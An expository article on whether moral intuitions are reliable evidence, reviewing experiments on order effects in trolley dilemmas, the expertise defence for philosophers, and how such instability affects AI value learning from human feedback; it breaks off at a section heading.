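# Order effects, time pressure and incidental disgust: are moral intuitions reliable evidence for moral theories and for machine value learning?

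## Moral intuitions as evidence and the problem of irrelevant influences

A moral intuition is a moral judgment about a case that seems true to a person who has not inferred it from other beliefs. Most people who imagine a surgeon killing a healthy visitor for his organs judge the act wrong before they look for a principle that explains why. Moral philosophers use such judgments as evidence for and against general theories. Since the 1990s, psychologists have reported that these judgments shift with things that seem to have no bearing on right and wrong, such as the order in which a person meets a set of problems, the time available to answer, or a bad smell in the room. Some philosophers conclude that moral intuitions deserve less trust as evidence. A similar doubt applies to AI systems that engineers train on human moral judgments.

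### How a verdict on a case tests a theory

The British philosopher W. D. Ross wrote in 1930 that the moral convictions of thoughtful, well-educated people are "the data of ethics", much as sense perceptions are the data of natural science. Bedke gives the modern version of this idea in *Intuitionism in Ethics*. If something seems true to you, that is some reason to believe it, though other evidence can defeat that reason. A stick half in water looks bent even to people who know about refraction and do not believe that it is. Similarly, a philosopher who has come to think that only outcomes matter may still feel that the surgeon does wrong. Bedke therefore separates the intuition (the seeming) from the judgment a person finally makes. Experiments record people's answers, so in practice the experimental debate is about judgments.

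*The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985) illustrates the method, starting from a puzzle by Philippa Foot. The driver of a trolley with failed brakes may steer away from five workmen onto a side track, where he will kill one. A surgeon may not cut up one healthy man to save five patients who need organs. Each act kills one person and saves five, so the puzzle is why only the driver's is permissible. Foot's answer was that killing one is worse than letting five die. The surgeon faces exactly that choice, so he must let the five die. The driver will kill people whichever way he steers, so he should kill fewer.

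In Thomson's variant of the case, the driver has fainted, and a bystander stands next to a switch that would turn the trolley. If the bystander does nothing, he lets five people die but kills nobody, so Foot's principle would require him to leave the switch alone. Thomson thinks he may throw it, and therefore rejects the principle. She has no separate proof that he may, so her argument depends entirely on whether verdicts like this one deserve trust.

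### Switch and Footbridge

Psychologists call the bystander's case Switch and usually pair it with Footbridge, which some studies call Push. In Footbridge, you stand on a bridge over the track beside a large man, and the only way to stop the trolley before it hits the five is to push him in front of it. Both are sacrificial dilemmas, cases in which harming one person would save several others. Thomson reported that everybody she had asked thought it impermissible to push the man.

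Larger samples show less agreement. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected answers from 70,000 visitors to a website. Averaged over countries, 81% endorsed the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. In Loop, the trolley goes onto a side track, as in Switch, but the five survive only because the body of the one man there stops it. The ranking of the three cases was the same in every country. The percentages are less reliable than the ranking, because the participants were volunteers and about a third of them were young, college-educated men.

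Two principles conflict in these cases. The first, to save the greater number, favours acting every time. The second is the Doctrine of Double Effect, usually traced to Thomas Aquinas, which says that it can be permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that good. One standard version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, has four conditions. The act must be good or at least indifferent in itself; the agent must intend only the good effect; the bad effect must not produce the good one; and the reason for allowing the harm must be serious enough to match it.

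A test from Thomson's paper illustrates the difference between a means and a side effect. If the one person vanished just before you acted, you could still save the five in Switch by turning the trolley, but not in Footbridge, where you need the man's body to stop it. His death is part of the plan in a way that the death on the side track is not, so the doctrine can allow turning the trolley and forbid pushing the man.

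The doctrine fits the usual pattern of answers, but not perfectly. In Loop you also need the man's body, yet most people accept the sacrifice. Thomson doubted that an extra stretch of track could make a major moral difference. Footbridge, unlike the other two cases, also involves laying hands on someone. A person who objects to pushing the man in Footbridge may be responding to the use of him as a means, to the physical force, or to both, so their answer shouldn't be counted as support for the doctrine.

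Still, the answers bear on the two main families of moral theory. According to consequentialist theories, whether an act is right depends only on how good its outcome is. According to deontological theories, some acts are wrong even when they would produce the better outcome, because they break a duty or violate a right. The common verdict on Footbridge is evidence against the simplest consequentialist theories. The common verdict on Switch is awkward for a deontologist who thinks one may never kill an innocent person.

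### What philosophers already filter out

Moral philosophers rarely let a single intuition settle a question. Their dominant method is reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls made famous in 1971. You adjust your principles to fit your judgments, and your judgments to fit your principles, in the light of the relevant arguments, until they agree. Someone who believes that lying is always wrong, and also that it would be fine to lie to save a life, has to give up one of these beliefs. In the "wide" version that most philosophers favour, you also consider rival principles and background theories, and any judgment is open to revision.

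According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the mainstream view admits only considered judgments, which a person makes when reasonably well informed, not scared or upset, and with nothing to gain from the answer. A shorter encyclopedia article with the same title adds that Rawls would drop judgments that change over time or that a person holds with little confidence. McMahan's *Moral Intuition* describes a similar precaution. Someone who suspects that a religious education they now reject still influences their beliefs about abortion can start instead from related beliefs about killing that they hold with more confidence.

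The idea that some intuitions are tainted is old, and philosophers have a procedure for dealing with such intuitions. But the procedure relies on people noticing an influence so that they can set it aside. People usually know when they are frightened or have money at stake, but they are much less likely to know that they would have answered differently had they read two problems in the opposite order.

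### Stability, reliability and evidential weight

It is easy to slide from "people's answers change" to "people's answers are worthless". Three separate ideas lie along that slope.

Stability is how often a person gives the same answer to the same question when it is asked on different occasions or presented in different ways. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people in several sessions which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney, and repeated some of the pairs. Someone who picks patient A on Monday and patient B from the same pair on Thursday is unstable on that question.

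Reliability is how often a way of forming judgments yields true ones. Stable judgments can be unreliable, as when a man brought up to believe that slavery is acceptable says so every time he is asked. Instability, however, does reveal some error. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, points out that if a person holds two inconsistent beliefs, at least one is false, and we can know this without knowing which. The experiments can therefore reveal errors in moral judgment without first settling which moral judgments are true.

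The evidential weight of a judgment is how much it should raise or lower confidence in a moral claim or theory. Suppose two people tell you that pushing the man in Footbridge is wrong. The first gets nine out of ten such cases right, and the second does no better than chance. The first person's verdict should make you much more confident that pushing is wrong, but the second's should not change your confidence at all, however sincere and certain that person sounds.

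Some changes in moral judgment are not a sign of unreliability. In 2008 Thomson reversed her verdict on Switch and argued that the bystander may not turn the trolley after all. She had reasons, and moral argument would be pointless if it never changed anyone's mind. Keswani and colleagues make the same distinction for AI, arguing that a system should follow people when their values develop and ignore changes that come from tiredness or inattention. These two kinds of change are hard to tell apart because a record of choices alone looks the same in both cases.

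### The worry, and three different influences

In its simplest form, the worry is that a factor that cannot bear on whether an act is wrong changes whether people call it wrong. Demaree-Cotton gives the example of an accent. Anyone who judges it wrong to turn the trolley is committed to judging it wrong when somebody describes the same case in a Scottish accent, so something would have gone wrong if the accent changed the answer. Psychologists call a difference in answers a framing effect when it comes from how a case is presented and not from its content. For example, people are more willing to approve of throwing the switch when the question mentions the five people it saves than when it mentions the one it kills. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argues from evidence of this kind that no moral intuition is justified without independent support.

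The influences at the centre of the debate differ more than the word "irrelevant" suggests. In an order effect, people's answers to a problem depend on which problems came before it, and so on what they are comparing it with. Someone who reaches Switch straight after Footbridge has just been thinking about shoving a man to his death. That may contaminate the second answer, or it may draw attention to something that matters in the second case and that the person would otherwise have missed. The lecture notes *Framing Effects* raise the second possibility, and suggest that Thomson might even feel vindicated by it, since she contrasts cases to expose morally relevant differences.

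Time pressure, an experimental limit on how long a person may take to answer, reduces how much they can think. If hurried and unhurried people disagree, a defender of intuitions can reject the hurried answers and keep the unhurried ones, provided that extra thought improves moral judgment.

Incidental disgust is disgust with a source unrelated to the case, such as a foul smell or a bitter drink. It adds a feeling without offering a new comparison or reducing the time people have to think. Disgust at the act itself could be relevant, because some philosophers hold that emotions are one way we perceive moral facts, but nobody thinks that disgust at a smell in the laboratory helps people perceive anything about a trolley case. Of the three influences, incidental disgust is the clearest example of one that should make no difference, so a large and dependable effect of it would most damage the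 claim that moral intuitions are reliable evidence.

### Why the worry reaches machine learning

Value learning means training an AI system to infer what people value from their choices, ratings or comparisons. The most direct way is to collect moral verdicts and train a model to reproduce them. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes Delphi, an experimental system trained on 1.7 million crowdworker judgments of everyday situations. A more common way is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Liu, Shi and Sun survey from a statistician's point of view in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one, which is called pairwise comparison. A second model, the reward model, then learns to give each response a score *r* that fits the annotators' choices. Developers usually assume that the probability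 of preferring response A to response B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If the scores are equal, people choose each response half the time, and if A scores one point higher, they choose it about 73% of the time. Finally, developers train the original system to produce responses that score highly.

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that engineers favour comparisons partly because people score inconsistently. But people still make each comparison at a certain speed, in a certain mood and after certain other questions. The reward model is trained only on the resulting choice, so if something irrelevant tipped it, the formula still treats the choice as information about what people value. Besides human annotators, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists two other sources of such labels, which are feedback from other AI models and automatic checks on whether a task succeeded. Automatic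 checks don't exist for moral questions such as whether it is wrong to push a man off a bridge.

### Reading the size of an effect

How much these influences matter depends on how far they shift people's judgments. Some studies report the percentage of people who approve of an act under each condition. Others average people's ratings and report an effect size, *d* (or *g*, which includes a correction for small samples). This is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual ratings spread around their average. If one group's average rating of an act's wrongness is 4.0 on a seven-point scale, another group's is 4.3, and the standard deviation is 1.5, then *d* is 0.3/1.5, or 0.2. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.2 means that about 58% of the higher group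 lie above the other group's average, compared with 50% if there were no effect. For a *d* of 0.5, the figure is about 69%.

Ratings can shift without changing people's verdicts. An average that moves from 5.8 to 5.5 on the same scale also gives a *d* of 0.2, yet nearly everyone who called the act wrong before may still call it wrong. Bedke cautions against hasty readings of the experiments on these grounds, since people might reliably approve of an act but be unreliable about how strongly they approve.

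## How the order of problems changes moral judgments

In an order experiment, one group judges Switch and then Footbridge, another judges them in reverse, and the experimenter compares the groups' answers to each case. Psychologists have run these experiments with ordinary people since the 1990s, and they usually find that order affects Switch more than Footbridge. People approve less of turning a trolley in Switch if they have just read about pushing a man in front of one in Footbridge, but reading Switch first barely changes their judgment of Footbridge.

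### What the experiments found

In *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) gave people three series of dilemmas, each in one order for some people and in reverse for others. Order changed the answers in the series made up entirely of trolley problems. It had no major effect in the two series that mixed different kinds of dilemma, and Petrinovich and O'Neill concluded that such effects "were not always large nor did they always appear".

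Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011) reanalysed these data case by case in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*. One of the mixed series contained Switch and two medical cases in which a doctor kills a healthy person to save five. On a scale from −5 to +5, Switch averaged 2.9 when it came first and 1.5 when it came after the medical cases, whose ratings hardly changed. In the trolley series, the ratings changed for Switch but not for Footbridge. These results seem to suggest that order affects the cases people approve of, but researchers reanalysing data can find patterns by choosing comparisons after seeing the results, and the ratings of two of the three approved cases in the trolley series did not change.

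Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello ran a cleaner test, reported in *An Experimental Investigation of Emotions and Reasoning in the Trolley Problem*. In 2006 they gave Switch and Footbridge to 62 Italian law students, 35 of whom saw Switch first. Of those 35, 94% found turning the trolley acceptable, compared with 78% of the 27 who saw Footbridge first. Pushing the man was acceptable to 46% and 48% respectively. Only two students in the Switch-first group and six in the other objected to turning the trolley. The paper reports no significance test, but Fisher's exact test on those counts gives a probability of about 7% that a gap at least this large would appear if order made no difference. The well-known 94% and 78% figures are therefore weak evidence on their own. Order made a larger difference to whether students thought that turning the trolley meant intentionally killing the one person. Only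 29% of those who saw Switch first said it did, compared with 59% of those who had already read Footbridge.

Wiegmann and colleagues then ran their own experiment at the University of Göttingen, with 25 people in each order and three workers in danger instead of five. They placed three intermediate cases between Footbridge and Switch, so that each problem differed only slightly from the one before. They also asked separate groups of 20 students to judge a single case each, as a baseline unaffected by earlier problems. The average ratings, on a scale from 1 (the agent should "not at all" act) to 6 ("absolutely"), were as follows.

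| Case | Judged alone | Series starting with Switch | Series starting with Footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge | 1.95 | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| Drop a man onto the track through a trapdoor | 3.40 | 3.24 | 2.12 |
| Divert a second train, with a person inside, into the path of the first | 4.15 | 3.84 | 2.52 |
| Divert an empty train into its path, running over a person on the way | 4.40 | 3.84 | 2.52 |
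| Switch | 4.45 | 4.08 | 2.68 |

The ratings in the series that started with Switch stay fairly close to the baselines. In the other series, the ratings of every problem after Footbridge fall towards the Footbridge rating. The difference for Switch is a *d* of about 0.95. The order also changed verdicts on Switch, as 8 of 25 people disapproved of turning the train when they judged it first and 17 of 25 did when they judged it last. With groups this small, the true *d* could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.5.

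The effect arose because people were more likely to carry disapproval from case to case than approval. Of the 20 people who began by refusing to push the man, 17 still disapproved when they reached Switch. Of the 17 who began by approving of Switch, 11 had switched to disapproval by the time they reached Footbridge. Wiegmann and colleagues think the small steps made the effect unusually strong because no case looked fundamentally different from the one before. They had no comparison group without the intermediate cases, so this is a guess, but it is reasonable because studies with only two cases found smaller effects.

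Liao, Wiegmann and colleagues (2011) found in *Putting the Trolley in Order* that order also affects judgments of Loop, which people find less permissible after Footbridge than after Switch. Thomson used the common verdict that Loop is permissible to cast doubt on the Doctrine of Double Effect. She introduced Loop as a variant of Switch, so her readers come to it from the case that makes them more likely to accept it. Liao and colleagues conclude that intuitions about Loop should not count as evidence. That seems too hasty, but the finding does show that a philosopher who relies on Loop needs a reason to prefer the answer people give after Switch.

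Order effects also occur outside trolley cases. Demaree-Cotton describes an experiment by Haidt and Baron in which a man selling a car lies about a defect to a stranger, an acquaintance or a friend. Among people who judged the stranger's case first, 88% rated the lie to the friend as worse than the lie to the stranger, compared with 66% of those who judged the friend's case first.

Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014), in *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas*, used stories about burning buildings, sharks and poisonous fumes. In one version of each story, a bystander saves three people by using a fourth person's body, for example as a battering ram against a blocked exit. In the other version, the fourth person dies as a side effect. Approval of the side-effect versions fell from 3.87 to 3.33 on the six-point scale when a version that used the person's body came first, a *d* of about 0.4. Approval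 of the versions that used the person's body stayed at about 2.6 in both orders. The effect did not clearly depend on whether the two stories shared a setting, so reading about a shark could affect a judgment about a fire.

The basic result has replicated well. Wiegmann and Waldmann gave Switch and Footbridge to 172 people online, and approval of Switch fell from 4.40 to 3.51 when Footbridge came first (a *d* of about 0.6), while approval of Footbridge stayed at 2.4. *Sacrificing objects instead of persons* (Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann, 2023) repeated this with 162 new participants and found a *d* of 0.60 for Switch. A further experiment in the same paper found 0.69, and neither experiment found an effect for Footbridge. Alex Wiegmann is an author of most of these studies, but Lanteri and colleagues, who had no connection with him, also found the effect, and other psychologists, including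 Tania Lombrozo, came across it while studying something else.

### Why Switch moves and Footbridge does not

A desire to be consistent could explain the answers of the 17 people in Göttingen who refused to push and then disapproved of everything that followed, but it doesn't explain the asymmetry. Someone who has just said that a bystander may not kill one person to save several can feel bound to say so again, but someone who has just approved of killing one to save three should feel equally bound to approve of the push.

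Schwitzgebel and Cushman have suggested that when two verdicts clash, the weaker one changes, and that the verdict on Footbridge is stronger because emotion backs it. Wiegmann and Waldmann tested a version of this idea that treats verdicts nearer the middle of the scale as weaker. They raised the number of people in danger from three to 1,000. Approval of the push, when it came first, rose to 3.08, near the middle, and approval of turning the train rose to 4.94. If the weaker verdict changes, the order of the problems should now affect Footbridge and not Switch. But Switch fell to 3.66 after Footbridge, and Footbridge again showed no significant change. This result counts against the idea, though less than Wiegmann and Waldmann suggest, because an average near the middle can come from people who are quite certain but disagree with one another.

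Wiegmann and Okan (2012), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgment*, asked some people to read Footbridge without answering any question about it. Reading it lowered these people's approval of Switch as much as it did for people who had given an answer. So the effect does not depend on people wanting to be consistent with an answer they have stated. It could still depend on them wanting to be consistent with an opinion they formed silently, since people probably form one when they read about a man being pushed off a bridge.

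Lanteri and colleagues offered a speculative explanation that puts more weight on emotion. Brain-imaging studies by Joshua Greene and others had found that cases like Footbridge engage regions associated with emotion more than cases like Switch do. On this view, most people have the same strong reaction to the push whatever they have read before, and that reaction lingers and disturbs the cooler reasoning they would otherwise apply to Switch. Reasoning about Switch first has no such lingering effect on the reaction to the push, which would explain the asymmetry.

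Later experiments mostly go against this explanation. Wiegmann and Okan had people read an upsetting story before Switch, either about a brother and sister who sleep together or about a couple who let their baby starve while raising a virtual child in an online game. Neither story changed the ratings of Switch, whereas reading Footbridge first lowered them from 4.02 to 3.28 in the same experiment. Wiegmann and Okan did not measure how upset their participants were, so the stories could have produced the wrong emotion or too little of the right one.

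That reply is harder to make about another of their experiments, in which the bystander pushes the man to his death and saves nobody. This is surely at least as upsetting as the ordinary Footbridge, yet people who judged it first rated Switch almost the same as people who judged Switch alone (4.26 compared with 4.40). The result also counts against the idea that Footbridge affects judgments of Switch by reminding people of a simple rule against killing, because a pointless killing should be a strong reminder of that rule.

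Wiegmann and Waldmann attribute the order effect to how people picture the causes and effects in each case. In Switch, the death is a side effect. It and the rescue lie on separate causal paths, so a person can attend to either one and leave the other in the background. In Footbridge, the death is the means of the rescue, so both lie on the same path. A person can't trace that path to the rescue without considering the death, but can easily stop at the death without considering the rescue.

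Suppose a person reads Footbridge first. Their attention goes to the path from the act to the death. Switch contains a similar path, so they notice it there and judge the act more harshly. If they read Switch first, they will probably attend to the path from the act to the rescue, as most people do. Footbridge contains no separate path of that kind, so reading Switch first doesn't change how they judge it. Wiegmann and Waldmann compare this to an ambiguous drawing of a fork, in which people normally see four prongs but see three if they have just looked at a drawing that clearly has three.

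This account makes predictions that the others do not, and several have been correct. Wiegmann and Waldmann had people rate turning the train on a scale from a clear case of killing (1) to a clear case of saving (6), and the average fell from 3.95 to 3.13 if Footbridge came first. The rating of the push was about 2.5 in both orders. The law students' answers about intentional killing changed in the same direction.

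Wiegmann and Waldmann also wrote a reversed version of Footbridge, in which a bystander pushes three people off the track and the train continues and kills one person further along. The rescue and the death are still on a single path, but the rescue comes first. People approved of this push. They also approved slightly more of Switch after reading it (4.69, up from 4.28), although the difference was only marginally significant. When the two pushing cases were presented together, neither affected the rating of the other, even though their ratings were very different. If Footbridge had left a lingering bad emotion, it should have lowered approval of the second push.

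The account is still incomplete. A case in which someone pushes a man to his death and saves no one clearly draws attention to killing, so one might expect it to lower approval of Switch, but it did not. Wiegmann and Waldmann limit their theory to dilemmas, which excludes this case but doesn't explain why the first case must involve saving a life for attention to the killing to carry over to the next.

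Mihailov and colleagues found another difficulty when they replaced the people with teacups. In one case, a toy train threatens five cups, and someone can divert it towards one cup. In the other, a toy truck threatens the cups, and someone can stop it by throwing a cup at it. These cases have the same causal structure as Switch and Footbridge, but this time order affected both judgments. Approval of diverting the train fell after the throwing case (*d* = 0.45), and approval of throwing a cup rose after the train case (*d* = 0.27). The second effect should not occur if judging the train case cannot influence judgments of the throwing case. Mihailov and colleagues suggest that causal paths matter less when the thing sacrificed has no rights, but they admit that the result is puzzling.

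The same paper replaces the push with a remote-controlled trapdoor, which people find less upsetting. The gap between the two cases still depended on their order, and Mihailov and colleagues count this against the emotional explanation. The evidence is weak, because neither case on its own showed a significant order effect, and the emotional explanation also predicts a weaker effect in a less upsetting case. The causal account has the most support so far, mainly because of the mirror-image push, but no explanation covers all the results.

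### Whether order is really irrelevant

The order of two problems seems obviously irrelevant to whether an act is wrong, but Horne and Livengood (2017) point out in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism* that most of the experiments also vary something else. The first group has read only Switch when it judges that case, while the second group has already read another case. The groups therefore differ in what they have had a chance to think about. This could explain why they judge Switch differently, just as two jurors might disagree about a defendant because only one of them had heard the second witness.

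Horne and Livengood call a difference of this kind an updating effect, which experimenters detect by asking for an answer after each case. They define a genuine ordering effect as a difference that remains when people answer only after seeing all the cases. Both jurors have then heard both witnesses, but in different orders.

Horne and Livengood use the distinction between updating effects and genuine ordering effects against the argument that moral intuitions are unreliable because order influences them. Experiments do show updating effects, but a judgment is not always unreliable when an earlier case affects it. There is much less evidence of genuine ordering effects in moral judgment. Horne and Livengood add that if we rejected every judgment with such an effect, we would also have to reject perception, memory, testimony and careful reasoning, all of which are sensitive to order.

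Schwitzgebel replies that nobody needs such a strict principle, because what matters is how large and common the effects are. This is a good answer to the worry about general scepticism. He largely agrees with the other point, that most studies of people new to these problems do not rule out learning.

Footbridge makes killing impossible to overlook, so people who then return to Switch may notice that turning the trolley also kills someone who was in no danger. The description of Switch already includes this death, but they may have passed over it on first reading because the case is presented as a rescue. People would learn less from the reverse order, because both the rescue and the killing are already obvious in Footbridge. Learning would therefore produce the asymmetry too, and the causal account could equally well describe how people learn or how they make mistakes.

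Comparing cases may not make moral judgments more reliable. Footbridge lowers approval of Switch, and the mirror-image push seems to raise it. Each comparison brings out a real feature of Switch, but a person who has seen only one comparison may give that feature too much weight. A newly noticed feature can also mislead. The law students were more likely to call turning the trolley intentional killing after reading Footbridge, and a supporter of the Doctrine of Double Effect would say that those students had come to confuse a means with a side effect.

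In the usual experiment, people who judge Switch first do not judge it again after Footbridge. Wiegmann and colleagues even designed their computer task so that nobody could change an earlier rating. This made sense for their purpose, but it removed the most informative response. Wiegmann and Waldmann report ratings of 4.40 for Switch judged first and 3.51 for Switch judged second. If the first group judged Switch again after Footbridge and lowered their rating to about 3.5, the two groups would agree once they had read the same things, and the original difference would have been an updating effect. If the first group stayed at 4.4, people with the same information would still disagree because of the order in which they read it.

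Some of them might stick to 4.4 just to avoid contradicting themselves. A better design would have other participants read both cases, in one order or the other, before answering any question. Agreement between the groups still would not prove that anyone had learned something, because Footbridge might have distorted everybody's view of Switch in the same way. Asking again a week later would help, because a temporary shift of attention should fade, while an insight about Switch should last and people should be able to say what it was.

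A few existing results come closer to this standard. Wiegmann and colleagues mention studies of legal decisions and of children's moral reasoning that changed the order of the information within a single case. The order affected people's judgments even though they answered after hearing everything. In contrast, after the law students had judged both trolley cases, Lanteri and colleagues asked them whether intentionally killing someone differs in moral responsibility from letting someone die, and 74% said yes in each group. The order had affected their verdicts on Switch but not this more general opinion, although 62 students are too few to rule out a modest difference.

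Professional philosophers provide another test of the learning explanation, because most of them knew the trolley cases long before any experiment began. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) report that philosophers' judgments shift with order at least as much as other people's.

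## Whether philosophers are less affected

Most participants in these experiments were students or internet volunteers with no training in ethics. A philosopher can therefore accept every result and still trust the judgements of trained philosophers, who may be harder to sway. Philosophers call this reply the expertise defence. As Rini recounts in *How not to test for philosophical expertise* (2015), Kirk Ludwig compares philosophy with mathematics, where nobody distrusts the professionals just because ordinary people have unreliable intuitions about infinite series.

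Opponents point out that mathematicians can check an intuition against a proof, but a philosopher who misjudges a trolley case may never find out. Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues argue that training without such feedback is unlikely to improve intuitions. Kauppinen, in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, grants that philosophers lack this feedback but thinks that training helps in other ways. Philosophers read and invent many cases, so they should be good at ignoring details that don't matter. They also learn distinctions that other people may miss, such as the one between violating a right and permissibly infringing it.

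The defence is usually that philosophers' intuitions are less open to distortion. Schindler and Saint-Germier (2022), in *Philosophical Expertise Put to the Test*, call this the "immune experts" version. Rini points out that philosophers might instead have the same unreliable intuitions as everybody else but use them better, for instance by discarding the weak ones. An experimenter can test whether philosophers are immune by changing the order of two cases, but testing whether they use their intuitions well also requires looking at the principles they go on to accept.

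### Professional philosophers and the order of cases

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) compared philosophers with other academics and with non-academics. Everyone judged several pairs of cases, some of which resembled Switch and Footbridge. Other pairs were about moral luck, such as a drunk driver who hits a tree and one who hits a girl, or about acting and failing to act, such as snatching away a drowning person's life vest and not offering them one.

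Participants rated how morally good or bad each act was on a seven-point scale, and the experimenters counted how many people gave both cases in a pair the same rating. Since order mostly affects ratings of Switch, the two ratings should match more often when Footbridge comes first. *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios* (Schwitzgebel, 2011) gives the percentages for the trolley cases.

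| Group | Same rating for both cases, Switch first | Same rating for both cases, Footbridge first |
|---|---|---|
| People outside academia | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and a specialism or competence in ethics (91 people across the whole experiment) | 50% | 75% |

Rating the two cases the same is defensible, and a simple consequentialist probably should. But the order of the questions changed how many people did so, by 19 percentage points among philosophers and by 15 or 16 in the other groups. The differences between groups are small and could easily be due to chance. The other kinds of case gave similar results, and over the whole experiment philosophers tended to shift slightly more than other people.

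Kauppinen objects that moral philosophers want to know whether an act is permissible, not how bad it is. Someone who thinks two acts are both wrong may still think one is worse. This objection to the measure is fair, but it applies to every group, so it doesn't explain why philosophers did no better than the others.

After all the cases, Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked whether using one person's death as a means of saving several others is morally better than, worse than or the same as causing a death as a side effect. Of the philosophers who had seen Switch first, 62% gave the answer that fits the Doctrine of Double Effect, compared with 46% of those who had seen Footbridge first. When the order of the moral luck cases pushed people in the same direction as the order of the trolley cases, the figures were 70% and 28%.

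This was the more worrying result. Everyone had read the same cases by that point, so a standard objection to order experiments on laypeople, that participants are responding to different information, did not apply. The result also suggested that philosophers were choosing principles that justified whatever the order had led them to say, rather than filtering out its effect.

### Why experts might simply remember

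Rini objects that philosophers and other people were not doing the same task. Philosophers already know such cases and remember how they responded to them. A lecturer who has taught the trolley problem for twenty years does not need to work out a new answer, and the order of two questions should not change what the lecturer remembers. On Rini's reading, the shifts probably came from fleeting or uncertain reactions rather than from the considered judgments that philosophers try to build theories on. Rawls drew this distinction in 1951, so it is not an ad hoc response to the experiments. Rini admits that a problem remains if philosophers cannot tell which of their judgments are considered.

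In *Comment on "How not to test for philosophical expertise"*, Buckwalter replies that there is no evidence that philosophers answer from memory, or that memory resists order effects. Many of the 17 scenarios in the 2012 experiment were also new to them. In one, a firefighter can save five children only by smashing a window with a beam, which will knock a toddler off a platform outside. In another, a lazy construction worker throws bags of concrete off a roof and kills a passer-by. Philosophers probably had no remembered answers to these cases. This makes the order effect less puzzling, but leaves open whether order would change philosophers' answers to the cases they know best.

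### Reflection, familiarity and stable opinions

In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman answered with a second experiment that gave experts every chance to do well. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. The trolley cases were close to the famous ones. Everyone judged Switch and either Footbridge or a version in which a lever drops someone through a trapdoor into the path of the runaway boxcar.

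Half the participants were in a reflection condition. They were told to consider arguments for and against their first reaction, and how they might respond to other versions or descriptions of the case. After reading each case, they had to wait 15 seconds before answering and could then take as long as they liked. The median time spent on the first case rose from 49 seconds to 98, and on the second from 34 to 66.

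The order effect was as clear as before. On a scale where 4 means "neither good nor bad" and higher numbers are worse, the average rating of Switch rose from 3.2 when it came first to 4.2 when it came second (*d* = 0.62). Across all respondents, 24% rated Footbridge and Switch the same if Switch came first, and 45% did if Footbridge came first. For the trapdoor and Switch, the figures were 46% and 70%.

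Reflection made people more likely to distinguish the cases. In the reflection condition, 39% gave both cases the same rating, compared with 54% of the others. But the experimenters detected no reduction in the effect of order. Kauppinen reports that, among philosophers told to reflect, about 23% gave both cases the same rating when Switch came first and 39% when Footbridge came first.

Experience did not seem to help either. Of the philosophers, 77% said they already knew the trolley problem and the Doctrine of Double Effect, 40% said they had held a stable opinion about them before the experiment, and 20% claimed expertise on them. Schwitzgebel and Cushman detected no smaller order effect in any of these groups. With both trolley pairs combined, 26% of philosophy professors specialising in ethics rated the cases the same when Switch came first, and 56% did when it came second. For the remaining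 philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%.

The study's failure to detect a benefit from philosophical training does not show that there is none. If about half the philosophers saw each order, the published percentages imply that order changed their rate of equal ratings by about 14 percentage points, compared with about 27 for the other academics. The paper reports a trend in this direction, but it could be due to chance (p = 0.08). In the ratings of individual cases, the order effect did not differ detectably between philosophers and the other academics, although the study had a good chance of detecting even a fairly small difference. The larger shift among ethics specialists could also be due to chance (p = 0.06), especially since it was one of many subgroup comparisons. Training in philosophy may therefore help somewhat, but there is no sign that specialising in ethics adds anything.

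The result about stable opinions matters most for Rini's objection. If philosophers who call their opinions stable shift as much as those who don't, they cannot easily tell which of their judgments to discard. But a questionnaire is a crude way to test this, because few professionals like to describe their opinions as unstable, and someone who reports a stable opinion about the trolley problem may be thinking of a favourite theory rather than a fixed verdict on each case.

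The effect of order on philosophers' endorsement of the Doctrine of Double Effect did not replicate. Philosophers endorsed it 59% of the time when Switch came first and 62% when it came second, a small, non-significant difference in the opposite direction from the original. The margin of error allows for a difference of at most about 6 points in the original direction, compared with 16 points in 2012. The conditions differed from the original, since half of these philosophers had been told to reflect and all of them had judged some other problems before the question about the doctrine. Only 66 were in conditions close to the original and had not heard of earlier research on philosophers' answers, too few to tell whether the original effect was real. Still, the claim that order changes philosophers' principles now depends on one experiment whose result the same researchers could not replicate.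 Kauppinen reasonably takes this as a sign that philosophers do not simply fit their principles to their latest verdicts.

Besides trolley cases, the same study used a problem about a disease expected to kill 800 people. One programme will save 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Some participants read a version that gave the number of people who would die instead of the number who would be saved. Among philosophers who met this kind of problem for the first time in the experiment, 79% chose the gamble when the outcomes were given as deaths, and 32% chose it when they were given as people saved. Among the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%.

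This framing effect is harder than an order effect to explain as learning, because nobody had read an extra case that might have taught them something. It could still reflect a sensible reading of the words. David Mandel argues that people take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make the certain option look better than it is. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the same words should then have the same effect when the problem comes second, but people who had just seen a similar problem with the opposite wording gave answers closer to an even split.

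### Irrelevant options and five other biases

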